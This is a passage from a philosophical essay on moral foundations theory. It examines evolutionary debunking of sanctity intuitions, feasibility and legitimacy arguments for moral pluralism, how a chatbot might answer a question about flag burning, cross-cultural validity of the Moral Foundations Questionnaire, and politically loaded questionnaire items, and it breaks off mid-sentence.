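Suppose, with invented numbers, that we start out 20% confident in *M*, which is odds of 1 to 4. Suppose also that we had a 60% chance of finding the intuition if *M* were true and a 20% chance if it were false. Finding it then triples the odds to 3 to 4 and raises our confidence to about 43%. If the chance was 60% either way, finding it teaches us nothing about *M*. Surveying more people doesn't help much if they all got the intuition from the same place. If ten thousand people learned to revere the flag from the same school ceremony, their responses are closer to one piece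 of evidence than to ten thousand.

### Would evolution undercut care as well?

A debunking argument is meant to show that a belief is unjustified by explaining where it came from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Epistemology* describes an evolutionary version, according to which human morals are adaptations for survival and reproduction and so have nothing to do with moral truth. If our ancestors would have evolved the same intuitions whatever the moral truth was, the two probabilities in the formula are equal.

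Anyone who dismisses sanctity merely because it evolved has to dismiss care too, because both have the same kind of history. The theory traces sanctity to the avoidance of disease, and ancestors who kept away from contaminants were healthier whether or not anything was sacred. Similarly, parents who responded to a crying child left more descendants whether or not suffering is really bad.

The philosopher Hanno Sauer, who wrote a book on debunking arguments (Sauer 2018), is wary of those that target only some moral judgments. According to Klenk's review, *Hanno Sauer, Debunking Arguments in Ethics*, he thinks such arguments can easily overgeneralize to other judgments. Huppert (2015) argues in *Origins of Moral Relevance* that our most fundamental moral beliefs have the same emotional, intuitive and evolutionary origins that critics cite when they call moral judgments unreliable. The critics'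 standards for reliability may come from similar processes too.

A critic of sanctity could reply that disgust is out of date, since a clean flag carries no disease. Sauer (2017), in *Between Facts and Norms*, calls this kind of argument an argument from obsoleteness, and Greene's camera also illustrates it. But care has also spread far beyond its original trigger. If it evolved to protect our own children, then concern for a stranger's child or a pig is as new a use as reverence for a flag. Few people think that compassion for strangers is a malfunction, so the critic needs a moral argument for why the extension is an improvement in one case and a mistake in the other.

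A better reason to trust care more is that we can check it against our own experience of pain. Anyone who has had a toothache has a reason to think pain is bad that doesn't depend on any feeling about children. To conclude that other people's pain is also bad, she only has to accept that her own isn't special. It is harder to think of a similar check on the intuition that a flag is sacred. The check on care isn't fully independent, since natural selection also explains why we dislike pain. A religious believer might also say that she has experienced the sacred as directly as anyone has experienced a toothache. Still, the check gives care some support that sanctity seems to lack. This difference doesn't come from the evolutionary explanation, which applies to both care and sanctity.

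Some philosophers respond to debunking by changing their view of what morality is. Sharon Street argues that evolution poses a problem for moral realism, the view that moral truths are independent of what anyone thinks or feels. One response is to give up realism and say that moral truths depend on our attitudes. In that case, evolution did not distort our view of morality, because it helped create the attitudes that morality depends on. Sanctity would then regain much of its standing, but only for people who would still care about it after reflection. That would be a kind of pluralism, but it couldn't establish that a Philadelphia student who sees nothing wrong with cleaning a bathroom with a flag is missing something.

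Loyalty faces its own problem. The Humanist's *Does Evolution Undercut Moral Knowledge?* warns that if our starting judgments already favor our own group, making them coherent may only refine the bias. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports the charge that reflective equilibrium is conservative. In its example, a man who sought reflective equilibrium in 1950 could have started from the judgment that homosexuality was morally impure, which was the dominant view in the United States and Europe until recently, and built his principles around it.

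A defender can answer that reflective equilibrium covers more than moral judgments. The man could have considered facts about gay people's lives and about what triggered his revulsion, and then trusted the revulsion less. That is a good answer, but it works only if he trusts some other judgment more, such as that it is cruel to punish people who hurt nobody. Reflection won't correct his judgments if they all share the same bias.

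A high average on the MFQ's sanctity items is therefore poor evidence that sanctity matters. It would be better evidence if people kept the intuition after getting accurate information, time to think and good arguments against it, and if societies had arrived at it independently. A little research of this sort has used the story of Julie and Mark, the siblings who sleep together once. When an experimenter argued with people who condemned them, only about 16% changed their minds. Joshua Greene and two colleagues later gave people either a good defense of the siblings (revulsion at incest evolved to prevent inbreeding, which contraception also prevents) or a bad one (incest increases the amount of love in the world). The good defense was more persuasive, but only among people who had to wait and think before answering, so good reasons can weaken at least some of the condemnation.

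### Rules that humans can live by

The feasibility argument makes no claim that anyone's intuitions are true:

1. People can't stop caring about loyalty, authority and sanctity.
2. Moral rules must be ones that humans can live by.
3. Humans can't live by rules that recognize only care and fairness, because such rules would require them to stop caring about the rest.
4. So moral rules must make room for loyalty, authority and sanctity.

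Line 2, the bridge premise, follows from the principle that "ought" implies "can". Huppert defends something close to it. He thinks it is misguided to set standards for moral judgment without understanding its psychology, because many of the processes involved are part of human nature and hard to switch off. Sauer's example is the theory that we should always choose the act with the best consequences, which may be useless as a guide if humans can't work out which act that is. Neither argues for the whole list of foundations on this basis.

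This argument leads to pluralism about workable rules. Hardly any parent could follow a rule against spending more on their own children than on anyone else's, and that is an objection to the rule even if favoritism toward one's own children is regrettable. A utilitarian can accept this objection without changing her mind about what matters. She will choose rules that people can follow, and allow parents some favoritism because they would show it anyway.

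Line 1 seems to be false. The Philadelphia students who regarded cleaning with a flag as a personal preference had no obvious difficulty living that way. Attitudes to gay sex changed within a lifetime in countries where most people had once thought it impure. Moral foundations theory itself holds that a culture can suppress a foundation. The finding that made the theory famous, that moral profiles differ between people, also counts against the feasibility argument, because the more they differ, the less plausible it is that humans can't live without a given foundation. Even when a concern is natural, morality may require people to resist it. Thomas Hobbes, as Huppert describes him, thought that people become fit to live together only by deciding to act against their natural tendencies.

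A defender can weaken "can't" to "can't without serious drawbacks". Rules that go against strong feelings need more enforcement and cause more resentment, and people break them more often. This claim is much more plausible, and it fits Caven's view that our emotional dispositions are partly innate but that culture can change them somewhat. But these drawbacks are only one consideration. Abolishing slavery imposed enormous losses on people who believed in it, and it was still right. To decide when the drawbacks are too great, the defender needs another premise, such as Haidt's premise that laws should produce the greatest total good, and the argument then becomes something like his case from social cohesion.

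One strict version survives. People can control what they do much better than what they feel. A veteran who sees a protester burn a flag probably can't decide not to be angry, but he can decide not to hit anyone. It is therefore reasonable to object that a rule against his anger is infeasible, but not that a rule against hitting people is.

Foundation scores record what people care about now, so they can't settle how far people can change. It would be more useful to follow people who emigrate or leave a strict religion, and communities that give up an old norm. The case for protecting their concern for authority or purity is weak if that concern fades within a few years and they are no worse off, and stronger if it keeps returning in new forms.

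### Terms that people who disagree can accept

The third argument is about power:

1. People who live under the same institutions disagree about how much loyalty, authority and sanctity matter, and much of this disagreement would survive good information and sound reasoning.
2. Institutions that have power over people who reasonably disagree owe them terms they can accept.
3. People who care deeply about these foundations can't accept terms that dismiss their concerns as prejudice, and people who don't care about them can't accept terms that simply impose them.
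4. So institutions should settle such questions by procedures that are fair to both sides, without adopting either side's morality as the official one.

The bridge premise, line 2, comes from Rawls's political liberalism, which holds that a society's basic terms should be acceptable to reasonable citizens with very different religions and philosophies. The argument leads to pluralism about fair procedure. It would apply even if only one value were real, as long as reasonable people couldn't agree on which one.

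Caven uses psychology to support a modified version of Rawls's view. On his account, people's emotional dispositions depend on their genes, culture and individual experiences, so they give different weights to values that most of them recognize. Two people in the same situation could know the same facts, reason correctly and still reach different moral conclusions. Institutions therefore couldn't expect everyone to agree eventually, or assume that people who dissent are confused.

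Sauer discusses a possible example, the finding by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen that white Southerners in the United States tolerate violence in response to insults more than Northerners do. They traced this to herding economies, where a thief could take everything a man owned and a reputation for toughness protected him. The philosophers John Doris and Alexandra Plakias argue that neither ignorance nor bias explains the difference. In his later book, according to Klenk's review, Sauer replies that the disagreements have to concern important matters, and that people increasingly agree about equality, the standing of individuals and the wrongness of gratuitous violence. If Sauer is right, institutions have fewer disputes to settle but still need a fair way to settle the rest.

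This argument also depends less on moral foundations theory than the other two. Johnston, Ciuk and Lopez (2025), in *Estimating moral disagreement in American politics*, point out that the evidence for moral disagreement between left and right rests largely on the MFQ, which they think has significant limitations. But an opinion poll can establish that Americans disagree about flag burning. Psychology becomes relevant when someone claims that the disagreement would disappear if the other side learned the facts.

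The Dutch ethicist Bert Musschenga asked in 2013 whether the theory could help divided societies with their moral conflicts, as Haidt hoped. He argued that people who understand where their opponents' views come from may respect them more but may be no closer to ending the conflict. A woman who learns that her neighbor opposes same-sex marriage out of a concern with sanctity may stop thinking him hateful, but they will still vote for different laws. Musschenga concluded that such conflicts are a matter for politics and call for a morality of compromise, in which each side accepts less than it thinks right.

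Compromise has well-known difficulties. *Is Moral Compromise Feasible?* begins with the philosopher Avishai Margalit's remark that it seems "both necessary and impossible". Someone who believes that abortion is murder can hardly be content with a law that permits it in the first twelve weeks. Some compromises are also wrong in themselves. The American Compromise of 1850 helped to hold the Union together, but it included a law that made free states help return people who had escaped from slavery, and those people had no say in the agreement.

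A defender of compromise can say that it requires people to put up with its terms without having to believe they are right. The opponent of abortion can accept the twelve-week law for now while still calling abortion murder and campaigning to change the law. This helps answer the objection that compromise is impossible. The defender also needs a limit on acceptable compromises to deal with the case of 1850, and the obvious one is that everyone who has to live under the terms must count as a party to them.

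### Are both sides equally defensible?

One possible premise is that fair terms lie halfway between the two sides, or even closer to the conservative one. *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives* explains that, on moral foundations theory, liberals may find it harder to understand conservatives than the reverse, because conservatives share liberals' concerns but liberals don't share all of theirs. Sauer thinks Haidt and colleagues conclude from this that, if reasoning can't resolve political disagreements, each side has to acknowledge the other's foundations. On this argument, it is up to liberals to move because conservatives already acknowledge liberals' foundations.

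Sauer attacked this argument in a 2015 paper that later became a chapter of his book. Klenk explains that, for Sauer, the argument needs both Haidt's moral foundations theory and social intuitionism, the account of moral judgment in Haidt's 2001 paper, to be true. Sauer argues that they can't both be true.

Haidt's best-known evidence for social intuitionism is that people condemn the siblings in the story of Julie and Mark and then can't give a good reason. But if sanctity is a respectable moral concern, people who say "it's degrading" have given a good reason. If that isn't a good reason, their judgment is unsupported, and it is unclear why liberals should make room for it. Sauer concludes that the two sides are asymmetric, but that the burden falls on conservatives.

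He is right that a sincere moral concern doesn't automatically deserve a place in the law. Supporters of a ban on a polluting factory can point to illness, which nearly everyone wants to avoid, while supporters of a ban on desecrating flags have to persuade people who don't regard flags as sacred. But that doesn't make every conservative position weaker. Conservatives can defend respect for teachers by its effects on poor students, as Haidt does, and liberals also have intuitions they struggle to defend.

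The psychologist Peter Ditto would probably question whether reasons of this kind are as neutral as they seem. In *The Illusion of Public Reason*, he presents evidence that moral intuitions shape reasoning on both sides, so that each sees its own views as principled and logical and the other's as hypocritical. A liberal may talk about harm because she already dislikes a policy. DeMoor's *Embedded Public Reasoning* also treats Haidt's findings as a challenge to the idea that citizens can settle their disputes by reasoning together. However, other people can test a claim about harm whatever the speaker's motives were. If a mayor who wants a factory's land says the factory is making children ill, his motive won't change the results of the children's blood tests. Ditto's evidence is a good reason to have opponents check each other's arguments, but not to treat all arguments as equal.

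To apply the legitimacy argument, we would need to know which terms people can accept even when they lose. Researchers could show people with opposed views several procedures, such as a vote, a court ruling or a citizens' panel, and ask them, before they know the result, which they would accept. The MFQ measures how much people care about authority, but not whether they would tolerate a decision that went against that concern.

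### A chatbot and a burning flag

The three arguments can fail separately, as a few imagined discoveries about sanctity show.

| Suppose we discovered that | Evidence argument | Feasibility argument | Legitimacy argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| intuitions about sanctity are unreliable | fails for sanctity | unaffected | unaffected, if people who trust those intuitions can still be reasonable |
| people can lose their concern for sanctity at little cost | unaffected | fails for sanctity | unaffected |
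| everyone in a country agrees about sanctity | stronger, if they reached agreement independently | unaffected | has no dispute to settle |

They also give a chatbot different instructions. Suppose an American user writes that his neighbor burned a flag at a protest, and asks whether that was wrong. The Constitution protects flag burning as a form of protest, but that doesn't settle the question, because people can have a right to do something wrong. The US Flag Code recommends burning as a dignified way to dispose of a worn-out flag, so people must be angry about the contempt they think the protester expressed, not the burning itself.

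Under the evidence argument, the chatbot may give an opinion. It could say that many people's sense that the act was wrong is some reason to think it was, but that the case against it is weaker than the case against cruelty, because people disagree more about it and the intuition has less independent support. It should also consider what the neighbor was protesting. The chatbot shouldn't base its conclusion on a poll alone. If 70% of Americans disapprove of flag burning, it doesn't follow that flag burning is 70% likely to be wrong. The chatbot's confidence should depend on how people came to disapprove and whether they would still disapprove after hearing the other side.

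The chatbot can't use feasibility to judge the neighbor, but feasibility does affect its advice. The chatbot shouldn't tell the user that he is wrong to feel angry, since he probably can't help it, but it can tell him not to retaliate. The argument also gives developers no reason to build reverence for flags into the model itself, because the premise is about what humans can live by, and a chatbot has no patriotic upbringing to overcome.

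The legitimacy argument is the only one of the three that could require the chatbot to withhold its verdict. Even if the chatbot had excellent grounds for thinking the neighbor wrong, its developer might owe users on both sides a service that doesn't officially condemn either. The chatbot would then explain why some people see the act as a betrayal and others as legitimate dissent, in words that each group would recognize as its own, and let the user decide. This is close to Overton pluralism, but it is based on what the developer owes users rather than on the possibility that both answers are true. A compromise in Musschenga's sense might also cover what the chatbot helps with. The chatbot could draft both a speech defending the protest and a letter condemning it, which would leave many people on each side a little dissatisfied.

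How far this duty extends to a private company is debatable. Rawls was concerned with a society's basic institutions, which people can't easily leave, whereas someone who dislikes a chatbot's opinion about flags can use another chatbot. The duty is much stronger if a public school requires its pupils to use the chatbot, or if an immigration office uses it to assess applicants' answers about patriotism. An applicant who thinks flags are only cloth can't apply elsewhere, and she shouldn't lose her case because the model gives loyalty as much weight as most of the country does.

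## Whether the list of foundations follows American left and right

Some critics doubt that moral foundations theory accurately describes what people disagree about. They think its categories reflect the quarrel between American liberals and conservatives, so the questionnaire places anyone who takes it on an American political spectrum. This matters to a company or public office that owes fair treatment to people who disagree with each other, because it needs an accurate account of their disagreements.

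### Categories as well as questions

Psychologists can fix a slanted question by rewriting it, but the critics also object to the list of foundations itself. Even if Democrats and Republicans agreed that every item on the MFQ was neutral, the critics would still object if the list had three entries for things American conservatives moralize and none for some of the things the left moralizes. A devout Pole who wants a bigger welfare state might then be classified as half liberal and half conservative, although she and her neighbors see nothing mixed about her views.

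In *Deconstructing the elephant and the flag in the lavatory*, the psychologist Helen Haste (2013) warned that the political spectrum is complex and diverse, and that research on the foundations must avoid "parochial US political concerns and models" to be truly useful. *Moral foundations, political identity and culture outside the USA* (Castilla-Estévez, 2026) gives examples of what an American model could miss. Marxism and the workers' movement shaped the left in much of continental Europe. In the former Soviet bloc, the main division is often between nationalist and socialist positions on one side and liberal and globalist ones on the other. In the Philippines, where parties are weak, people divide over leaders more than over ideas.

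### A group morality for the left

Janoff-Bulman and Carnes (2016) make the most specific version of the charge in *Social Justice and Social Order*. They think Haidt and his colleagues listed only the kind of group morality that conservatives favor. In their view, this is why the theory's claim that liberals rely mainly on the individualizing foundations seems to imply that only conservatives have a morality focused on the group.

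Their own model has six moral motives, which combine two ways of being moral (restraining bad impulses and actively doing good) with three objects of concern (oneself, another person and the group). The restraining motive for the group is Social Order, which protects the group through conformity and strict norms. They argue that loyalty, authority and purity all serve this motive. The active motive for the group is Social Justice, a shared responsibility for the group's welfare with an emphasis on equality.

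Jesse Graham, one of the theory's founders, had already objected that social justice is nothing more than care and fairness. Janoff-Bulman and Carnes reply that care and fairness concern identifiable people, such as a colleague who deserves a bonus, while social justice concerns how a whole society distributes its resources. They tested this on 311 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid tasks. A statistical model that merged Social Justice with helping and fairness fitted the answers clearly worse than one that kept them separate. Conservatism was positively related to Social Order (coefficient .55) and negatively related to Social Justice (−.65), and had no significant relation to the other four motives.

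A second study of 295 people produced these averages, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| | Social Justice | Social Order |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 5.56 | 3.01 |
| Libertarians | 4.80 | 2.84 |
| Republicans | 4.45 | 4.48 |

Janoff-Bulman and Carnes conclude that each side has its own group morality and that libertarians have none, but the averages don't fit this neatly. Republicans endorsed Social Justice about as much as Social Order, and libertarians scored above the midpoint on Social Justice, slightly higher than Republicans did. The sample also included only 47 Republicans and 42 libertarians.

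The studies give a good reason not to read "binding" as "concerned about the group", but they are less successful at avoiding American political categories. One Social Justice item is about whether better-off people should help provide resources for the most vulnerable. This is close to a question about support for redistribution, so the answers very likely follow politics. A list with one group morality for each party is more balanced than Haidt's, but it matches the American left-right divide even more closely.

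Some left-wing concerns also fit the existing categories. A woman who refuses to cross a picket line, although she badly needs the day's wages, is standing by her group, which is how the theory defines loyalty. Peter Levine, a self-described liberal, says in *Jonathan Haidt's six foundations of morality* that he would never leave a glass bottle in the woods. He suspects that the bottle would do very little damage, but he thinks of the woods as pure. If the MFQ gives people like these low scores on loyalty and sanctity, its questions are at fault. Concern about how a country shares out its wealth is harder to place, so the case that the list leaves something out is strongest there.

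### Where the list came from

The founders of the theory can reply that they took most of the list from research on other cultures. For the first version, in *Intuitive ethics*, Haidt and Joseph (2004) surveyed five works, four by social scientists and one by the primatologist Frans de Waal. Two dealt with what human societies have in common, two with how cultures differ, and de Waal's with the building blocks of morality in other primates. Haidt and Joseph listed the situations that, according to each work, people or chimpanzees react to with approval or disapproval, and counted how many works mentioned each. Suffering, reciprocity and hierarchy appeared in all five and became the foundations of care, fairness and authority.

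Haidt and Joseph added purity to the list because of their own and others' research on the many moral rules about food, sex, menstruation and corpses in Judaism, Hinduism, Islam and many traditional societies. One of their sources was the anthropologist Richard Shweder, who had worked in India. *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) cites his finding that Brahmins thought it immoral for a son to eat meat or cut his hair in the ten days after his father's death. Few Americans of any party would see anything wrong with that. In 2004, Haidt and Joseph mentioned loyalty to one's group only in an endnote, as a candidate foundation.

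This history refutes the claim that Haidt and Joseph simply restated the Republican and Democratic platforms as psychology. But the article already discussed American politics. They reported that American Muslims and American conservatives valued kindness, fairness, respect for authority and purity, while American liberals relied more on virtues connected with suffering and reciprocity. They also advised supporters of gay marriage to present it to conservatives as a source of order and stability. According to Castilla-Estévez, the research turned to ideology when the theory's founders noticed that their foundations could be linked to the two sides of the American "culture war" described in a 1991 book.

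The list is therefore easier to defend than the division into individualizing and binding foundations, which became prominent through the political studies. Shweder had divided morality into the ethics of autonomy, community and divinity. The binding group combines the last two, which is convenient for comparing American conservatives with liberals because conservatives score higher on both. The combination is less natural for a hermit who fasts alone to purify himself and takes no interest in his village. A follower of Durkheim could answer that shared ideas of the sacred hold groups together, but that is a claim about purity's effect on society, which the hermit may not care about.

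### Liberty, equality and proportionality

American politics had much more influence on the later changes. Economic conservatives complained that the fairness foundation was about equality, whereas they thought fairness meant people getting what they have earned. Outside the Beltway's *Why Moral Persuasion is So Hard* describes how the culture war changed in 2009 with the rise of the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement. The main disputes had been about abortion and homosexuality, but now they were about what fairness is and whether government threatens or defends liberty. The left-wing Occupy Wall Street movement also talked about fairness and liberty but meant different things by them. In *The Righteous Mind*, Haidt responded by making fairness mainly about proportionality and proposing liberty as a sixth foundation.

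Atari and colleagues changed the list again in 2023. They accepted that critics, including Janoff-Bulman and Carnes, had "rightly" faulted the theory for leaving out concerns about equality and ignoring systemic inequalities. Their questionnaire, the MFQ-2, has separate scales for equality and proportionality, and none for liberty.

If two bakers earn $80 from a market stall, and one worked six hours and the other two, equality gives them $40 each, while proportionality gives the first $60 and the second $20. Someone who cares about both may feel torn, and Atari and colleagues stress that a low score on one doesn't imply a high score on the other. The original fairness scale could not distinguish people who cared about equal shares from people who cared about reward for effort, so critics on both sides had found a real weakness.

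Although the distinction between equality and proportionality came from an American argument, Atari and colleagues found that the two were separate concerns in data from 25 populations. The worry is more about which ideas researchers think to test. In *Foundations of morality in Iran* (2020), Atari, Graham and Dehghani interviewed Iranians about their values as well as giving them the questionnaire. Across six studies with 1,945 participants, they found evidence of a further foundation, *qeirat*, which involves protecting and defending female relatives, partners and the nation. *Qeirat* isn't on the general list, and there is a principled reason to leave it off, since a foundation should appear in most cultures and they describe *qeirat* as specific to a culture. But anyone who looks only at an Iranian's standard foundation scores will miss it.

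In replies to a reader, Levine also asks why the foundations don't include the belief that men are entitled to sex and that women should submit to them. This belief has been common across cultures and, in his view, has an evolutionary basis. He would exclude it because he considers it a human failing, but that is a moral reason. Haidt could say that male dominance fails one of his other criteria, or that it falls under authority. Someone still has to decide which widespread attitudes count as moral and how to divide them, and the people who decided were mostly American academics.

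### Does a score mean the same thing everywhere?

If the categories are universal, the questionnaire should work in much the same way across cultures. Psychologists call this property measurement invariance. To see what can go wrong, take the MFQ's statement that chastity is an important virtue, and suppose that people's answers follow a simple rule:

answer = starting level + strength × concern for sanctity

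A woman and a man in different countries might have the same concern for sanctity, 2 units. In her country, the starting level is 1 and the strength is 1, so her answer is 1 + 1 × 2 = 3. In his country, schools praise chastity so often that everybody agrees a little more, whatever they feel about sanctity in general. The starting level there is 2 and the strength is also 1, so his answer is 2 + 1 × 2 = 4. A researcher who compared the answers would wrongly conclude that he cares more about sanctity.

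The strength can differ too. If it were only 0.5 in a third country, a gap of 2 units in people's concern would look like a gap of 1 in their answers. There are three levels of invariance to check:

- Configural invariance means that the same items go together in each group.
- Metric invariance means that the strengths also match. Researchers need this to compare how closely scores are related to something else, such as politics.
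- Scalar invariance means that the starting levels match as well. Without it, differences between the groups' averages may come from the questions.

The original MFQ does badly on these tests. Kathryn Iurino and Gerard Saucier analyzed students' answers to a 20-item version in 27 countries. They first tried the five-foundation model in nine of them, including the United States, India and Kenya. In every one, the model produced a correlation above 1 between at least one pair of foundations, which is impossible and suggests that the model had more categories than the answers could support. When they combined the nine countries' data, only 10 of the 20 items were most closely related to the foundation they were supposed to measure. A revised model worked in six of the next nine countries but in only two of the last nine.

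By contrast, *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable* (Doğruyol, Alper and Yilmaz, 2019) found support for the five foundations in 30 societies, but also found that how strongly items were linked to foundations differed between WEIRD cultures (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) and others. The two studies differ on whether the five categories appear everywhere, but neither gives researchers grounds for ranking countries by average scores on the short form.

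In his lecture notes *Moral Foundations Theory Reprise*, the philosopher Stephen Butterfill calls the repeated failures of scalar invariance the main empirical objection to the theory. They are a serious objection to the original MFQ. They are weaker evidence that the list is American, because the five-foundation model also failed in Iurino and Saucier's sample of American students, for whom a questionnaire built around American categories should at least have worked.

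Part of the problem may be that some foundations combine different concerns. *Remapping the foundations of morality* (Zakharin and Bates, 2021) found, in samples totalling 11,496 people, that models with five foundations fitted poorly and that loyalty split into loyalty to clan and loyalty to country. Loyalty to clan is probably much less partisan in the United States than loyalty to country, so how much loyalty scores differ between left and right may depend on how many items are about the country.

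The MFQ-2 is a serious attempt to improve on the original questionnaire. Atari and colleagues wrote new items and gave them to people in their local languages. They developed the questionnaire with 3,360 people in five populations, tested it on 3,902 people in 19 populations, and compared it with the original in a third study of 1,410 people. According to PsyPost, a psychology news site, its structure held up well across populations. Purity varied most with culture, and people in less WEIRD societies endorsed it more. Atari and colleagues also found that which foundations were most influential in the network of relations among them depended on the culture.

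These results make the six scales much safer to use outside the United States, but they can't show that the list is complete. Atari and colleagues chose the foundations first and then wrote items for each. Factor analysis, the method behind most of these tests, groups items that people answer in similar ways, so it can't detect a concern that none of the items mention. Janoff-Bulman and Carnes found Social Justice because they had written items for it, and *qeirat* emerged from interviews.

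### How closely the foundations follow politics

The evidence does not strongly support the idea that the foundations are only relabeled American ideology. If they were, scores should follow politics closely among Americans and less reliably elsewhere, but neither pattern fits the evidence very well.

Castilla-Estévez combined 175 samples from outside the United States, with 96,851 people from 89 countries, Hong Kong and Taiwan. These are the average correlations with being conservative or right-wing:

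| Foundation | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Care | −.15 |
| Fairness | −.24 |
| Loyalty | .28 |
| Authority | .39 |
| Sanctity | .36 |

The pattern matches the one that Haidt and his colleagues found in the United States, but it is fairly weak. People's self-placement on a left–right scale shares about 15% of its variation with their authority scores and 2% with their care scores (the squares of the correlations). Most of the variation in both scores is therefore not explained by left–right placement.

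The averages hide a lot of variation. Fairness and authority were more strongly linked with politics in countries with more individualist or egalitarian values, while sanctity was less strongly linked with politics in more traditional countries. Culture made no clear difference for care and loyalty. Castilla-Estévez also found that the MFQ-30 gave stronger links with politics than other moral foundations questionnaires did, for every foundation except care. The choice of questionnaire shouldn't matter much if they all measure the same concerns equally well, so this finding suggests that some of the political pattern comes from the MFQ-30 itself.

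Kivikangas, Fernández-Castilla and colleagues (2021), in *Moral foundations and political orientation*, had reached similar conclusions from 89 samples, many of them American. They found the basic differences between liberals and conservatives both among 33,804 independent participants and among 192,870 visitors to YourMorals.org, the website that supplied much of the theory's early data. But the website's data exaggerated the differences, partly because its visitors were unusually interested in politics. The link between foundations and politics also differed between Black and White respondents. As Castilla-Estévez reports, the binding foundations were more closely related to social than to economic conservatism, and the differences between left and right were greater in the United States and New Zealand than in the European countries Kivikangas and colleagues compared.

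Don Davis, Kenneth Rice and their colleagues compared Black and White Americans because, as PsyPost explains, Black Americans are on average both more religious and more liberal. Nearly nine in ten participants in the study used to create the MFQ had been White. Davis and colleagues gave the questionnaire to 1,183 Black and White undergraduates in two studies. In both, conservatism was less closely related to authority and sanctity among Black students than among White students. The questionnaire had metric but not scalar invariance, so it was reasonable to compare these relationships but not the two groups' average scores.

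In *Remapping the foundations of morality*, Zakharin and Bates note that Kivikangas and colleagues found correlations close to zero between foundation scores and politics in Black samples. This undermines attempts to infer people's politics from their foundation scores. For example, a Black churchgoer who votes Democratic, respects her elders and thinks chastity is important would score high on authority and sanctity. A researcher who took those scores as signs of conservatism would misjudge her politics.

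Her case also counts against the strongest version of the charge, that authority and sanctity are just names for American conservatism, because she scores high on both. The categories describe her values quite well, but it is a mistake to infer from them that she is on the right. Davis and colleagues suggest a more modest hypothesis, that liberals and conservatives rank the binding virtues differently.

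Another way to test the charge is to use a list with a different origin. Van Leeuwen, van Lissa and colleagues, in *Morality as cooperation, politics as conflict*, start from the theory that morality is a collection of rules for cooperation. They measured the resulting values in the United States (518 people), Denmark (552), the Netherlands (353) and an international online sample (1,337). Conservatism was consistently related to deference, which is close to the authority foundation, so Haidt's choice of categories can't fully explain that link, at least in Western countries.

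### Does politics come first?

Haidt's account of political conflict depends on the claim that moral intuitions shape people's politics. If people's politics shape their foundation scores instead, the scores could differ by party even if the list were neutral.

In 2017, Kevin Smith, Peter Hatemi and other political scientists reported that foundation scores were less heritable than political ideology. Heritability is the share of the differences between people that is associated with differences in their genes. Haidt responded on the website of his book, The Righteous Mind, that the study could be very important. He said everyone agreed that something about political identity is heritable, and that genes only predispose people to certain views.

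The study's finding of low heritability is compatible with nativism. Nearly everyone is born with two arms, and most people who have one lost the other in an accident, so the number of arms is innate but hardly heritable. Similarly, all children could be born about equally ready to learn about loyalty. Low heritability is a bigger problem for the idea that people inherit different moral intuitions, which then lead them to different parties.

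In 2019, Hatemi and colleagues tested more directly whether ideology or foundation scores come first, using surveys that questioned the same people more than once. People's ideology predicted their later foundation scores, but not the other way around. We would expect this if people join a political side and then learn what its members are supposed to care about. It also fits the finding that the political differences were larger among people with a strong interest in politics.

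The result may overstate the influence of politics, because the MFQ is a noisier measure than a question about ideology. When researchers test whether ideology predicts later foundation scores, they control for earlier foundation scores. If those scores are noisy, ideology can supply some of the information they miss and so appear influential. In the other direction, earlier ideology already predicts later ideology so well that foundation scores have little to add. Noise is unlikely to explain the whole result, but it makes it hard to say how much ideology and the foundations each influence the other.

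Political leanings and moral foundations may also have a common cause. *Moral “foundations” as the product of motivated social cognition* links the individualizing foundations to empathy, and the binding foundations to a desire to reduce uncertainty and, to a lesser extent, threat. Someone who dislikes uncertainty might be drawn to both conservative parties and respect for authority, without either causing the other.

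The theory allows for some political influence, since it says that culture edits the first draft of the moral mind, and a party can be part of someone's culture. But this influence makes a foundation score less like a fixed trait. If a party that used to be suspicious of patriotism starts waving flags at its rallies, its supporters may score higher on loyalty to country within a year or two, though they treat their friends and families as before.

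## Politically loaded wording in the questionnaires

Politics can affect a foundation score through a party's influence on its supporters, and also through the questions themselves, some of which are about politics or religion. Agreeing with one of these questions raises the score by the same amount whether the person is expressing a moral concern, a political opinion or both.

### Items with two readings

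One loyalty item in the *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* reads, "I am proud of my country's history." People can be devoted to their country and still disagree with this statement. A German army officer, for example, may think that loyalty to Germany includes being ashamed of the years from 1933 to 1945. In the United States, where left and right argue about how schools should teach the history of slavery, answering this item partly means taking a position in that argument.

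The authority scale includes "Men and women each have different roles to play in society." The statement doesn't mention an authority or anyone who ought to obey one. A woman who respects every judge and police officer might reject it because she believes men and women should have the same careers, while a man who despises the government might accept it.

The sanctity scale includes the statement "Chastity is an important and valuable virtue" and a question about whether someone "acted in a way that God would approve of". An atheist will probably rate God's approval as irrelevant and so lose up to 5 of the scale's 30 points, even if she feels strongly that some acts are degrading.

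The fairness scale, by contrast, leans left. One item states that it is "morally wrong that rich children inherit a lot of money" while poor children inherit nothing. A shopkeeper who has never cheated a customer but hopes to leave his shop to his daughter may well disagree, and his view of inheritance would then lower his fairness score.

Pilot data for the MFQ-2 suggest that the old fairness scale tracked opinions about economic equality, at least among Americans. Atari and colleagues gave the original questionnaire and a large set of new statements to 840 people in the United States and India. Among the Americans, fairness scores correlated at .47 with being upset by income inequality and .46 with wanting free basic services such as health care, but only .02 with thinking that people should be rewarded in proportion to what they contribute. In India the three correlations were .17, .25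 and .13. The scale's one item about inheritance can hardly explain all of the American link to equality, since the other five items don't mention money. Americans who care about fairness in general may also tend to favor equality. Still, a low fairness score in the United States barely predicts whether someone thinks people should get what they have earned.

Some items are political without clearly favoring either side. "It can never be right to kill a human being" counts toward the care score, and it could appeal to pacifists, opponents of abortion or opponents of the death penalty. Many other items, such as the one about whether someone was cruel, have no obvious political content.

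### Explaining politics with political answers

Researchers often use foundation scores to explain why people are liberal or conservative, and loaded items make part of that explanation circular. Suppose a psychologist says that conservatives disapprove of sex before marriage because they care more about sanctity, and his evidence is that they agree more strongly that chastity is a virtue. That agreement is very close to the disapproval he is trying to explain.

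A simple model shows how this affects a whole scale. Two of the six loyalty items are about the respondent's country. Suppose that answers to those two depend on national pride as well as on a general concern for loyalty. The average of the six items is then

score = concern for loyalty + ⅓ × national pride + noise

If the noise has nothing to do with politics, the covariance between the score and conservatism (how far the two rise and fall together) is

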